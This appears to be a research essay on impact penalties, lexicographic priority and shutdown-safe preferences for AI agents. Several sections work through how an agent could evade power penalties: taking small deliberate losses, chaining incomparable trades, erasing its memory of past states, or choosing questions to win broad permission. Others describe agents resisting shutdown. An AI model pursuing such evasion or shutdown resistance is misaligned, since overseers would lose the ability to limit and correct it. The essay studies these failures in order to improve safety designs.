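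Corrigibility doesn't guarantee that the assistant does good, either. Nayebi gives the example of a person who approves everything, including a task that does more harm than shutting down. To prove that people benefit overall, he assumes that the person always switches the assistant off when its action has a lower expected value than stopping.

Priority puts low impact above the task, but it says nothing about how the auxiliary goals compare with one another. Nayebi's low-impact utility adapts attainable utility preservation (AUP) and gives k auxiliary goals equal weight:

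low impact = −(1/k) × Σᵢ |expected score on goal i before the action − expected score after it|.

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and describe the state directly, but a designer could use rescaled attainable values instead. With 100 equally weighted goals, completely losing one ability counts as an impact of 0.01, the same as a drop of 0.01 in every ability. These changes may be incomparable with many others, and the equal weights decide every such comparison. The weights matter when every useful action changes something, but not when some action changes nothing, because that action has zero impact under any weights.

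### What strict priority assumes

The partial order came from dropping completeness, whereas Melvin Hausner in 1954 kept completeness and dropped continuity. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner proved that without this condition, preferences can still follow expected utility, but the utilities may be lists compared lexicographically. Because completeness still holds, a designer who adopts lexicographic priority can no longer leave pairs unranked.

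In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) look for a simple condition that leads to exactly two levels of priority. They assume an unsafe outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. Together with the standard conditions for safe outcomes, this means the agent first compares the probability of staying safe and considers expected utility only when those probabilities are equal.

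If D is the unsafe outcome in the example, the agent rejects even a one-in-a-billion chance of D and picks B. If the designer labels B unsafe too, the agent picks A. The designer still has to decide which gains in power count as unsafe.

For decisions over time, they add the assumption that past events don't affect preferences about the future. The second part of the utility then follows

value now = probability of staying safe later × reward now + γ × value later.

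A reward of 10 followed by a 10% chance of an unsafe event counts as 9, because the event cancels the value of what came before it. If rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. Under a constraint, the best policy may have to randomize, as it did with C and D.

Shakerinava and colleagues compare priority with a constraint and a penalty, using an agent that wants a short path to a target on the far side of a danger zone. Risk is the share of the path inside the zone. An agent that gives priority to low risk walks around the zone, while a penalty produces a shorter path that cuts through it. A constraint can produce either path, depending on how much risk it allows. A limit of zero gives the same path as priority. If every path crossed the zone, however, that constraint would have no solution, while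 priority would still select the least risky path.

### Can agents learn a priority?

Skalse and colleagues developed two kinds of learning algorithm for rewards ranked by priority. One learns a separate Q-value for each reward. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the top reward is within a tolerance τ of the best, then filters those the same way for each lower reward in turn. The other adjusts a policy directly, improving the top reward quickly and the lower ones more slowly, and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep the higher rewards close to the levels already reached.

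The Q-value algorithm provably converges to an optimal policy under strict priority if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The tolerance τ must also be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values, which is usually unknown in advance. (This condition presumably ignores exact ties, since those are the cases in which lower-priority rewards matter.) For a larger tolerance, the eventual loss on each of the top two rewards is provably at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 per decision therefore allows a total loss of up to 10 on each. The policy algorithm has the same guarantees as the ordinary method it builds on, so it may reach only a local optimum.

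Skalse and colleagues gave safety priority over performance in three simulated tasks and ran each algorithm ten times per task. In a grid with unsafe squares, the Q-value method was the safest but earned no reward, while the policy methods were about as safe as most of the alternatives and earned the most. In a busy road intersection, no algorithm avoided collisions much better than random driving, but rewards rose anyway. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent improves its second objective when the first is too hard. For a designer who wanted a veto, this is the wrong way to fail, because the agent pursues the task although it hasn't learned to be safe. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning.

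Separate levels of priority may still work better than very large weights. *LexiSafe* (2026) describes a method that learns from recorded data and optimizes each objective in turn. In one test with separate limits on crashing and speeding, it met whichever limit was ranked first. For a comparison agent with a single weighted objective, raising the crash weight from 10 to 5,000 didn't reliably reduce violations. This suggests that weights which enforce a priority in theory may not do so in a trained agent, though the test didn't use Nayebi's design.

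Thresholds also cause problems. A common method for learning thresholded priorities, described in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), clips each Q-value at its threshold, so all values above it count as equally good. Vamplew and colleagues had already shown that such methods can fail when the constrained reward builds up along the way. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) found another failure in a small maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad squares.

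The agent gets a reward only at the goal. With discounting, only the final move reaches the threshold. On every other move, the agent treats its first priority as unmet and takes the fastest route, through the bad squares. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the method clips the final move's value and then discounts it again for each earlier step. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal reachable meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason to actually go there.

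Tercan and Prabhu propose a method that adjusts the policy directly and avoids changes that would improve a lower objective but harm a higher one. In a maze of this kind, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with 7 of 10 in a maze where avoiding the bad squares was the first priority.

### Can a trivial difference outweigh any gain?

Under strict priority, an option with an impact of 0.001 loses to one with no impact, even if it would cure a disease. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only objectives that people would never trade off, and that these may be uncommon. The problem is worse when the agent estimates its values, because estimates almost never tie exactly, so the top criterion decides nearly every choice. In the five-option example, the agent does nothing when AUP's penalty is the top criterion.

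The usual reply is to allow some slack, so that the agent can use a lower-priority criterion to choose between options that are nearly equal on a higher-priority one. With a slack of 3, the agent keeps N, C and A, whose AUP penalties are 0, 2 and 3, and picks A. That result is sensible, but it matters how the designer applies the slack.

If the agent compares options in pairs, near-ties can produce a cycle. Suppose options N, A and B have penalties of 0, 3 and 6, and A earns more than N but less than B. A beats N and B beats A, because a penalty difference of 3 is within the slack and the option that earns more wins. But N beats B, because a difference of 6 exceeds the slack.

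The agent avoids the cycle if it measures slack from the lowest available penalty, much as the Q-value algorithm of Skalse and colleagues measures slack from the best value. Its choice then depends on options it doesn't take. If N and C become unavailable, A has the lowest penalty, so B falls within the slack and the agent switches from A to B.

A fixed threshold of 3 avoids both problems, but there may be no option that meets it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which is about agents that follow explicit norms, describes a procedure for this case, in which the agent keeps the actions that come closest to the threshold. The paper also notes that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

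Slack therefore answers the objection, but someone must decide how large a difference is trivial. Strict priority needs no such decision when many options tie exactly at the top, as they do for a criterion such as telling the truth. Exact ties disappear for a criterion such as keeping the off-switch working once outcomes are uncertain, because each action may slightly change the probability that the switch keeps working. The designer can at least set the slack for that criterion as a probability, which means the same thing for every unsafe event, whereas attainable values for different goals have no common unit.

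## What is lost when incomparable changes in power go unpenalized?

A penalty that follows the partial order exactly can apply only to changes that the order ranks. A designer who wants to limit the agent's power would therefore penalize a change only when the new state dominates the baseline. Suppose the penalty for such a change is λ times the total gain across the goals, and the penalty for any other change is zero. In the five-option example, the penalty is then 3λ for A and zero for B, C and D. The agent picks D, as it did under the lenient constraint. Raising λ doesn't help, because D's penalty is zero for any λ.

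### A small loss can excuse any gain

D raises the attainable value for goal 1 by 45 and lowers it for goal 2 by 0.1. Because of that small loss, D incurs no penalty. Without the loss, the penalty would be 45λ, and the agent would switch to B once λ passed about 1.96. An error of 0.1 in estimating goal 2 could therefore create or remove a penalty of 45λ. Option A gains only 3 units in total, but it is penalized because it doesn't lower the attainable value for any goal.

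Philosophers who study incomplete preferences ask how large a change must be to settle a comparison. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of someone who can't rank pistachio ice cream against mint. They may still be unable to rank them after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, but would choose pistachio if the shop added raisins instead. This gap in their preferences is local, because a large enough change makes the options comparable. A gap is global if the options remain incomparable however much either one improves or worsens. D's gap is open-ended in one direction, since D would still be incomparable with N if the value for goal 1 rose to five million, but adding 0.1 to the value for goal 2 would make them comparable.

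Large gains in power will often come with a small loss somewhere. Suppose an agent takes over a building, and each of fifty goals independently has a 90% chance of becoming easier to achieve and a 10% chance of becoming slightly harder. By the earlier calculation, the penalty would miss about 199 in 200 such takeovers.

A designer worried about side effects has the same problem in reverse. If the penalty applies only when the baseline dominates the new state, it applies to C. But the agent could reduce goals 1 and 2 to zero without penalty, as long as it also raised goal 3 from 5 to 5.1.

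### The agent can arrange a loss

An agent can also avoid a penalty by deliberately lowering its attainable value for one goal. Suppose goal 3 requires a spanner, and the agent puts the spanner down one step away while it takes option A. With γ = 0.99, the extra step lowers the attainable value for goal 3 from 5 to 4.95. The new state, (7, 6, 4.95), is incomparable with N, so the agent keeps both gains without a penalty, even though it can still fetch the spanner at any time.

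If λ is 2, the penalty for A is 6, so the agent would give up to 6 units of task reward for a sacrifice that removed the penalty. It might also sacrifice something that the task reward doesn't cover, such as somebody's vase. A penalty meant to limit power would then give the agent a reason to cause side effects.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't create this incentive, because it penalizes losses as well as gains. With SCALE set to 1, moving the spanner would raise A's penalty from 3 to 3.05.

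### Two free steps can add up to a gain

Suppose an agent trades equipment with other teams. It receives one offer, accepts it, and later receives another:

| State | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Compared with the previous state | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| After the first trade | 8 | 4 | 5 | incomparable | incomparable |
| After the second trade | 7 | 8 | 5 | incomparable | dominates |

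Each trade raises one value and lowers another, so neither is penalized if the penalty compares each step with doing nothing at that step. Together, the two trades raise goal 1 by 2 and goal 2 by 3. Fifteen similar pairs would bring goal 1 to 35 and goal 2 to 50, still without a penalty.

No better choice of score can solve this. Let F be any score that assigns a number to each state, and let the charge for moving from x to y be F(y) − F(x). Call the three states s, m and e, for start, middle and end. If both incomparable steps are free, then

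F(m) − F(s) = 0 and F(e) − F(m) = 0.

Adding these gives F(e) − F(s) = 0, so moving directly from s to e also goes unpenalized, even though e dominates s. A score that penalizes every dominating gain must therefore penalize at least one of the two trades.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the same reasoning to show that no utility function can represent someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them.

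A designer can penalize every dominating gain and leave both trades unpenalized by using a penalty that isn't a difference between scores. For example, the penalty at the start of this section is 5λ for moving directly from s to e and zero for going through m, so the agent can avoid it by going through m. The agent can avoid such a penalty whenever it can pass through a state that is higher than the end state on one goal and lower than the start state on another. Here, m has 8 on goal 1 while e has 7, and m has 4 on goal 2 while s has 5.

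An agent can use this only to a limited extent, because attainable value already includes whatever the agent could do next. If the agent knew the second offer was coming, it could attain 8 for goal 1 in the middle state by refusing the offer, or about 8 for goal 2 by accepting it. The middle state would then have values of about (8, 8, 5), and the first trade would incur a penalty of 6λ. If the agent expects the second offer with probability p, and we ignore discounting, the middle state's value for goal 2 is 4 + 4p, which is below 5 only if p is under 1/4. The agent can therefore avoid the penalty only if it thinks the later opportunities are unlikely or its estimates don't look far ahead. Both seem common outside small simulated worlds.

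### The same pattern in money pumps

The trading table describes a money pump when read backwards. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone with less than they would have had without trading. Moving from (7, 8, 5) to (8, 4, 5) to (5, 5, 5) takes two steps, each between incomparable states, yet the last state is worse than the first.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses a simple version. A person has an apple and can't rank it against an orange. She swaps the apple for the orange, then swaps the orange and one cent for the same apple. Neither swap went against her preferences, but she ends up with the apple she started with and one cent less. If she were indifferent between the fruits, she would refuse the second swap, because losing the cent would make it worse than keeping the orange.

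Nothing forces her to make the second swap, so she might keep the orange. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap anyway. Once she has the orange, the apple she gave up is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect her next choice, so any mistake must be in the first swap. That swap can lead to something worse than the apple and can't lead to anything she prefers to the apple.

But this caution makes her vulnerable to a more elaborate pump, in which Gustafsson shows that she has to pay. In terms of fruit, she starts with the apple and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

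1. Keep the apple and pay one cent.
2. Keep the apple and pay two cents.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one cent.

If she refuses every offer, she keeps the apple for free. She reasons backwards from the fourth and last offer, where she might choose either way. At the third, she takes the orange, since refusing might leave her with the orange minus a cent and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the orange. At the second, she is therefore choosing between the apple minus two cents and the orange, so she might again choose either way. At the first, she pays one cent to avoid the risk of paying two.

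Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. The argument depends on several further principles, including that earlier options no longer matter and that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely.

### Rules for choosing with incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects the claim about earlier options and proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. This policy protects her against the four offers. Once she refuses to pay one cent for the apple, she can't pay two, and once she refuses the orange, she can't take it minus a cent. If she refuses the first offer, she ends up with either the apple or the orange and pays nothing.

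The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her later choices. Suppose she has turned down X, and the policy now makes her take Z over Y because Y is worse than X. If Z were worse than Y, it would also be worse than X, by transitivity. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and not turned X down.

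Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, starts from what should count as an acceptable choice and argues that rational preferences needn't be complete or even transitive. His rule, Strong Maximality, removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that the person considers exactly as good as a removed one. For dominance, the second step removes nothing more, because any state that dominates one of two states with the same values also dominates the other. The rule is guaranteed to leave an option only if the preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. The majority preferences among P, Q and R form such a cycle, so Strong Maximality would remove all three.

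Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) adapts Bradley's rule to sequences. The agent discards any plan it currently finds acceptable if, at an earlier point, that plan was worse than another plan it currently finds acceptable. Petersen proves that agents using this rule with backward induction avoid sure losses, even when outcomes are uncertain.

Imprecise beliefs raise a similar difficulty. If a set of probability functions represents someone's beliefs, a gamble may have no single expected value. In *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*, Weatherson concludes that all earlier attempts to extend standard decision theory to such cases were incoherent, and proposes a more modest rule. In *Decision Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams develops a model of the mind in which a person's responses to an unsettled question can vary between occasions.

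Neither trade is penalized because the weights can vary in that way. The first trade fails to raise the agent's total power only under weights that count goal 2 at least three times as much as goal 1. The second fails to raise it only under weights that count goal 1 at least four times as much as goal 2. No positive weights meet both conditions, so under any fixed positive weights at least one of the trades raises the agent's total power. Gustafsson discusses a similar example by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which a person is undecided between two complete rankings and each swap in a money pump is an improvement according to one of them.

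### Can a penalty remember?

The simplest repair is to compare each new state with the starting state. That catches the two trades, since (7, 8, 5) dominates (5, 5, 5). But it makes a deliberate loss more effective, because a single permanent loss is enough to avoid the penalty, whereas under a step-by-step comparison the agent needs a new loss each time it gains something. If goal 3 stays at 4.95, no later state can dominate (5, 5, 5), however much goals 1 and 2 rise. Accidental damage would have the same effect. This repair also has the problems of any fixed baseline, such as the incentive to interfere with changes that other people cause.

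A designer could instead adapt Thornley's policy and charge the agent whenever its new state dominates any earlier one. A single loss no longer protects later gains, because the next pure gain dominates the state just after the loss. But the agent can still add a small loss to every gain:

| New state compared with | D | The two trades | One loss, then pure gains | A small loss with every gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
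| Doing nothing at this step | free | free | charge on later gains | free |
| The start | free | charge | free | free |
| Every earlier state | free | charge | charge on later gains | free |

For example, each action might add 2 to goal 1 and take 0.05 from goal 3. After 20 actions, goal 1 has risen from 5 to 45 and goal 3 has fallen from 5 to 4, and no state dominates an earlier one. If the agent instead halves the loss with each action, the total loss never exceeds 0.1.

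Storing past states also takes memory. The agent can forget a state that dominates another remembered state, because anything that dominates the first also dominates the second, but it has to keep the rest. If 1,000 states rank independently and at random on each goal, the earlier formula for Pareto fronts implies that the agent must keep about 76 of them with four goals and 845 with eleven.

The penalty then depends on the agent's history as well as its current state. An agent that moves from (8, 4, 5) to (7, 8, 5) is penalized if it began at (5, 5, 5) but not if it began at (8, 4, 5). An ordinary learning algorithm would need the remembered states included in its representation of the current state. A successor that starts with an empty record would also inherit the power its predecessor had gained without being penalized for it.

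The penalty could also use memory by leaving a step unpenalized only if there is a single set of weights under which neither that step nor any earlier unpenalized step raises the weighted total. After the first trade, only weights that count goal 2 at least three times as much as goal 1 would remain. The second trade would raise the total under all of them, so it would be penalized. D would still go unpenalized if it came first, because it doesn't raise the total under weights that count goal 2 at least 450 times as much as goal 1.

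Every incomparable step that such a rule excuses can narrow the set of remaining weights, so over time the rule may behave more like an ordinary penalty with fixed weights. Critics raise a similar worry about incomplete preferences, summed up in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* as the claim that they "want to complete". Petersen calls this trammelling and proves limits on it. If no new options appear, the agent's choices between unranked options remain arbitrary. If new options do appear, at least as many arbitrary choices remain as there are groups of options that the agent can rank within but not between.

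A commenter on Petersen's essay objected that this only moves the problem to the point when the agent picks a plan. After that, the agent acts as though its preferences were complete. If the plan involves nobody pressing the off-switch, the agent might stop people from pressing it.

### Whose ranking is missing?

The woman choosing in the apple example lacks a ranking. With a power penalty, the designer lacks the ranking, but the agent makes the choices and can still rank every option by its task reward.

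One reassurance from the philosophical debate is that the woman in the two-swap pump might stop after the first swap, so an exploiter can't rely on her losing money. That reassurance is weaker here, because the agent is in the exploiter's position and the designer's rule is in the woman's. An agent that earns task reward from both trades has a reason to make both, and to look for more such pairs.

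A person choosing for herself has a good reason to follow Thornley's policy, because it saves her from losses. A penalized agent has no such reason to remember its earlier states. It would avoid penalties if it could erase the record, so the designer has to enforce the rule and protect the record.

On the other hand, the objection about sunk costs loses its force, because a designer who wants to limit the agent's total gain since deployment has a reason to care where it started. This holds even if Gustafsson is right that an option someone gave up yesterday shouldn't affect what they want today. Thornley makes the related point that a designer needs to know only whether an AI agent can be trained to stick to an earlier plan, even if doing so is irrational by some philosophical standard. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that philosophers have also challenged other standard assumptions,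 namely transitivity, backward induction and the requirement that a preference between two options not depend on what else is available.

Thornley's own shutdown proposal shows how incomplete preferences can be useful when the agent itself has them. He wants to train agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown. Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of stopping early with 1 paperclip and a 10% chance of stopping later with 3. If it gives up one paperclip to make early shutdown unlikely, it has a 10% chance of stopping early with none and a 90% chance of stopping later with 2.

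An ordinary maximizer would resist shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the results for each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if it stops early, and 3 instead of 2 if it stops later. Since it has no preference about when it stops, it won't give up a paperclip to change the odds of stopping early. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions on how they choose, such agents never resist shutdown when resisting gives them a worse result at each length.

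In Thornley's shutdown proposal, the lack of a ranking removes the agent's motive to resist, and even a tiny disadvantage to resisting is enough to prevent it. In a power penalty, leaving a change unpenalized removes only a deterrent. The task reward still gives the agent a motive to take D, and no penalty offsets it. Thornley wants the agent's options about shutdown to stay unranked however much one of them improves. In a penalty, the same property lets the agent gain any amount of power on goal 1 without being penalized, as long as it loses 0.1 on goal 2.

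*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes handling shutdown with both a missing ranking and lexicographic priority for obeying a shutdown instruction. This priority means that no gain from evading the instruction can outweigh obeying it.

Designers may lack a ranking for different reasons. Gustafsson, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), considers someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against a career in law. This person's preference may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what it is. A designer could also not know how much each goal matters. In that case there is a correct penalty for D, and zero is probably far from it, since only the extreme weights mentioned above would leave D unpenalized. If there is no fact about how the goals compare, no number is correct, so zero isn't wrong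 in the same way.

### The case for leaving incomparable changes free

Most ordinary work involves trade-offs. Sawing a plank makes it easier to build a shelf and harder to build a long table. With discounting, even walking across a room is a trade-off, because it moves the agent closer to some goals and further from others. Turner and colleagues found that AUP agents with a low discount factor faced a substantial penalty just for moving, because their attainable values depended heavily on their immediate surroundings.

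Penalizing all these changes can stop the agent from doing harmless work. Suppose a harmless job has a task reward of 10 and takes 100 steps, and each step raises one attainable value by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1. The gains and losses cancel out by the end, but with SCALE set to 1, AUP subtracts 0.2λ for each step, or 20λ in total. The agent will do the job only if λ is below 0.5, but it prefers D to doing nothing until λ reaches about 2.2. So any λ high enough to deter D also prevents the job, while a penalty that doesn't apply to incomparable changes lets the agent finish it.

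Whether B raises or lowers the agent's total power depends on the weights, so leaving B unpenalized also spares the designer from guessing them. A penalty for a dominating gain doesn't require that guess, because it is justified under every set of positive weights. Someone who adopted the partial order because they distrusted weights therefore has reason to accept a zero penalty for B.

This defence is most convincing when there are few goals and the trade-offs are small. With many independent goals, almost all changes are incomparable, so a penalty that exempts incomparable changes rarely applies. The order also doesn't distinguish a step across a room from D, since both raise some values and lower others. To penalize D heavily and the step not at all, a designer has to use information about the size of the changes, which dominance leaves out.

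## How can incomparable changes be settled?

A designer can treat D differently from a step across a room by penalizing the largest gain on any single goal, considering a range of possible weights, or having the agent ask someone. The designer can also base the auxiliary goals on estimates of what other people will want to do.

### Charging for the largest gain

Under this rule, the agent pays

penalty = λ × the largest rise in V*_g over all goals g,

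or nothing if no value rises. In the five-option example, the largest gain is 2 for A, 4 for B, 45 for D and 0 for C. The agent picks D until λ reaches about 2.09, where 100 − 45λ falls to C's 6, and picks C above that. It never picks A. While λ is below 2, A beats C but D beats both, and by the time D drops out, C has overtaken A.

The penalty equals the worst case when nobody knows the right weights on the goals, only that they add up to λ. An option's weighted gain is highest if all the weight falls on the goal that rose most, and the penalty equals that gain. D's loss of 0.1 on goal 2 therefore doesn't reduce the penalty, and neither does moving a spanner out of reach. Splitting a gain into steps doesn't reduce it either. The two trades that escaped the dominance penalty now incur penalties of 3λ and 4λ, while going straight to the end state incurs 3λ.

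The same caution can rule out modest, useful gains. The harmless job described earlier has a task reward of 10 and takes 100 steps, each raising one value by 0.1. Its total penalty is 10λ, so the agent does the job only if λ is below 1, but λ must reach about 2.2 before the agent stops preferring D to doing nothing. A tolerance like the one for vetoes would exempt small gains, but someone would have to choose its size.

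The penalty also depends on which goals the designer includes, because adding a goal can raise an option's penalty but never lower it. If D also gained 60 on a fourth goal that no other option affected, the agent would pick A for λ between about 1.55 and 2. Each added goal also adds an estimate that can be too high. For an action that changes nothing, if the estimation errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 1.5 with 10 goals and about 2.5 with 100.

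The penalties also depend on how each goal's reward function is scaled. If the designer divides the reward function for goal 1 by 100, D's penalty falls to 0.45λ, while A's is λ because of its gain on goal 2. But no rescaling of the three original goals makes the agent pick A. A beats C only if A's penalty is below 4. In that case D's penalty is below 90, because D gains 22.5 times as much as A on goal 1, and D still wins.

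### Minimizing maximum regret

Regret compares an option with the best one available under the same weights:

regret = best available score − score of the chosen option.

Under the minimax regret rule, the agent picks the option whose largest regret, across all the weights the designer considers possible, is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule without endorsing it.

Suppose the weights can be anything from 0 upwards that adds up to 5, and an option's score is its task reward minus the weighted changes in attainable value. Regret is always largest at an extreme of the range, so it is enough to check what happens when all the weight is on one goal:

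| Option | Regret if only goal 1 counts | Regret if only goal 2 counts | Regret if only goal 3 counts | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 11 | 100.5 | 100 | 100.5 |
| A | 11 | 95.5 | 90 | 95.5 |
| B | 19 | 78.5 | 88 | 88 |
| C | 0 | 89.5 | 94 | 94 |
| D | 136 | 0 | 0 | 136 |

The agent picks B, whereas with the largest-gain penalty at λ = 5 it would pick C. That penalty amounts to a maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst-case score over the same weights. Minimax regret is more permissive because it also counts giving up D's task reward of 100 as a loss. If the weights add up to λ, the agent picks D when λ is below about 3.96, B from there up to 20, and C above 20. Although no option affects goal 3, including it strengthens the case for D, because D's extra power incurs no penalty if only goal 3 counts.

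The choice also depends on options the agent doesn't take. If D becomes unavailable, the maximum regret falls to 11 for C and 19 for B, so the agent switches from B to C.

Minimizing maximum regret over a narrower range of weights can even select A, which no single set of weights could do in the Pareto comparison. If only goal 1 counts and its weight is between 1.2 and 4, the maximum regret is 38.4 for A, 38.8 for B and C, 46 for N and 90 for D. A's tiny lead disappears if the agent may randomize. Picking D 30% of the time and C otherwise lowers the maximum regret to about 27, so this rule can also lead the agent to gamble on D.

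*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) uses regret to decide which questions to ask about an unknown reward function. The program starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It finds a policy with low maximum regret, along with the reward function and rival policy that would make that policy look worst. It then asks whether one of the rewards is at least as high as the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. It favours rewards that have wide ranges and belong to actions the chosen policy or its rival would take often.

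The test used 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, and a computer answered the program's questions from the true values. On average, the program found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one after fewer than 100. The total width of the ranges was still 68% of its initial value, so the program could settle what to do while most of the rewards remained uncertain. When the program always asked about the widest range instead, the total width fell to 16%, but regret fell more slowly.

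Policies chosen by regret came much closer to the true optimum than policies chosen by maximin. Because the regret-based questions were more informative, these policies also had better worst-case values after the first few questions, even though maximin is designed to maximize worst-case value. In a second test, the program allocated computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The regret method asked about 12% of the combinations, and the maximin method asked about 68%.

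These results suggest that a designer might not need to settle the weight on every auxiliary goal. But the simulated answers contained no mistakes, and *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) points out that inconsistent answers can rule out every possible set of weights. It also notes that calculating minimax regret is slow. Regan and Boutilier could calculate it exactly only for small problems, though their faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

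### Asking for permission

An agent can also ask people what it may change, so they don't have to put numbers on their preferences. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone until a person gives permission.

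In one example, a robot has to reach a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The robot first works out the best route for each combination of changes it might be permitted to make. It never asks about a feature that none of these routes would change, such as a box in an out-of-the-way corner.

The robot may ask one question about up to k features. For each possible question, it calculates the most value it could lose, under any possible set of permissions, by asking that question instead of another. It then asks the question with the smallest worst-case loss.

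Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on small grids with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search in much less time. A greedy shortcut often did as well when k was small but did worse as k grew. The algorithm's advantage was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets out of ten relevant ones. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

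This method assumes that the robot already has a safe way to do its task. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) drop that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot tries to find a safe policy, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In one example, two routes share one uncertain feature, and each also has one of its own. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, while starting with the feature most likely to be allowed takes 2.24. The best order depends on how likely each permission is, which the robot has to know in advance. Their method also assumes that the permissions are independent and that the person understands the list of features.

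### How many questions will people answer?

Real people may need to answer far more questions when weighing objectives against one another. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare outcomes of a transplant system on six objectives, including years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. The 26 people who finished answered an average of about 40 questions, and one of them needed 74. Those who gave up stopped after about 8. The resulting weights correctly predicted 76% of the finishers' answers to ten further questions.

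In simulations, Zilberstein and colleagues' method needed fewer questions than minimax regret, but it assumes that a person's preferences follow a weighted sum. They prove that without some structure like this, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Comparing changes across thirty auxiliary goals, the number in the gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation (AUP), could therefore take a lot of questions.

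Too many questions can burden people and lower the quality of their answers, so *Learning to Trust* (2025) proposes penalizing the agent for each question or limiting the total. A tighter limit may reduce performance. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025), robots succeeded more often when they could ask more questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many optional questions agents built on language models can ask, but doesn't count confirmations they must get before a consequential action. A designer could similarly exempt questions about large gains in power, so that the agent doesn't run out of questions before D comes up.

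### Who chooses the question?

If the agent chooses which questions to ask, its task reward influences that choice. Suppose the agent in the five-option example needs permission to raise the attainable value for goal 1 or goal 2. It can already take C. Permission for goal 1 would let it take D, while permission for goal 2 alone would add nothing useful, so it asks only about goal 1. If the person says yes while imagining a rise from 5 to 7, they have also permitted a rise to 50.

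More precise questions help, but the agent still has a reason to ask for the largest increase first. Suppose it can ask only once, for permission to raise goal 1 either to 9 or to 50. If it asks about 50 and the person would have allowed only 9, it misses B and loses 6 units of task reward. If it asks about 9 and the person would have allowed 50, it misses D and loses 88. An agent that minimizes regret therefore asks about 50.

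Zhang and colleagues point out that a badly chosen question can't make their agent unsafe, because anything without permission stays off limits. This protects people only if they understand what they are permitting.

The person may also find the options incomparable. Zhang's robots accept only yes or no. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as near-indifference, and Zilberstein and colleagues' algorithm treats "too close to call" as a near-tie. Both approaches can go wrong when the person really can't rank the options. Suppose someone can't compare either B or D with doing nothing. If B were exactly as good as doing nothing, goal 1 would need a weight of at least 3. If D were, goal 1 would need a weight of about 2.2, or slightly more if goal 2 counts too. No nonnegative weights satisfy both conditions, so two honest answers would appear to contradict each other.

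The agent can more safely treat "I can't say" as a lack of permission. It then leaves the feature unchanged, as it does with any other uncertain feature. Each such answer works as a veto, so the agent may do very little if people are often unsure.

### Using the goals that other people may have

All these methods still need a list of goals or features. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace arbitrary auxiliary goals with estimates of what others in the same environment may want to do. In the simplest version, other agents act after the first one finishes, and the first agent maximizes

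α₁ × its own task return + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final state).

Here V is a value function that someone else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficients, α₁ and α₂, set how much weight the agent gives to its own return and everyone else's. V can reflect how others would actually behave, so it needn't be the best return they could get.

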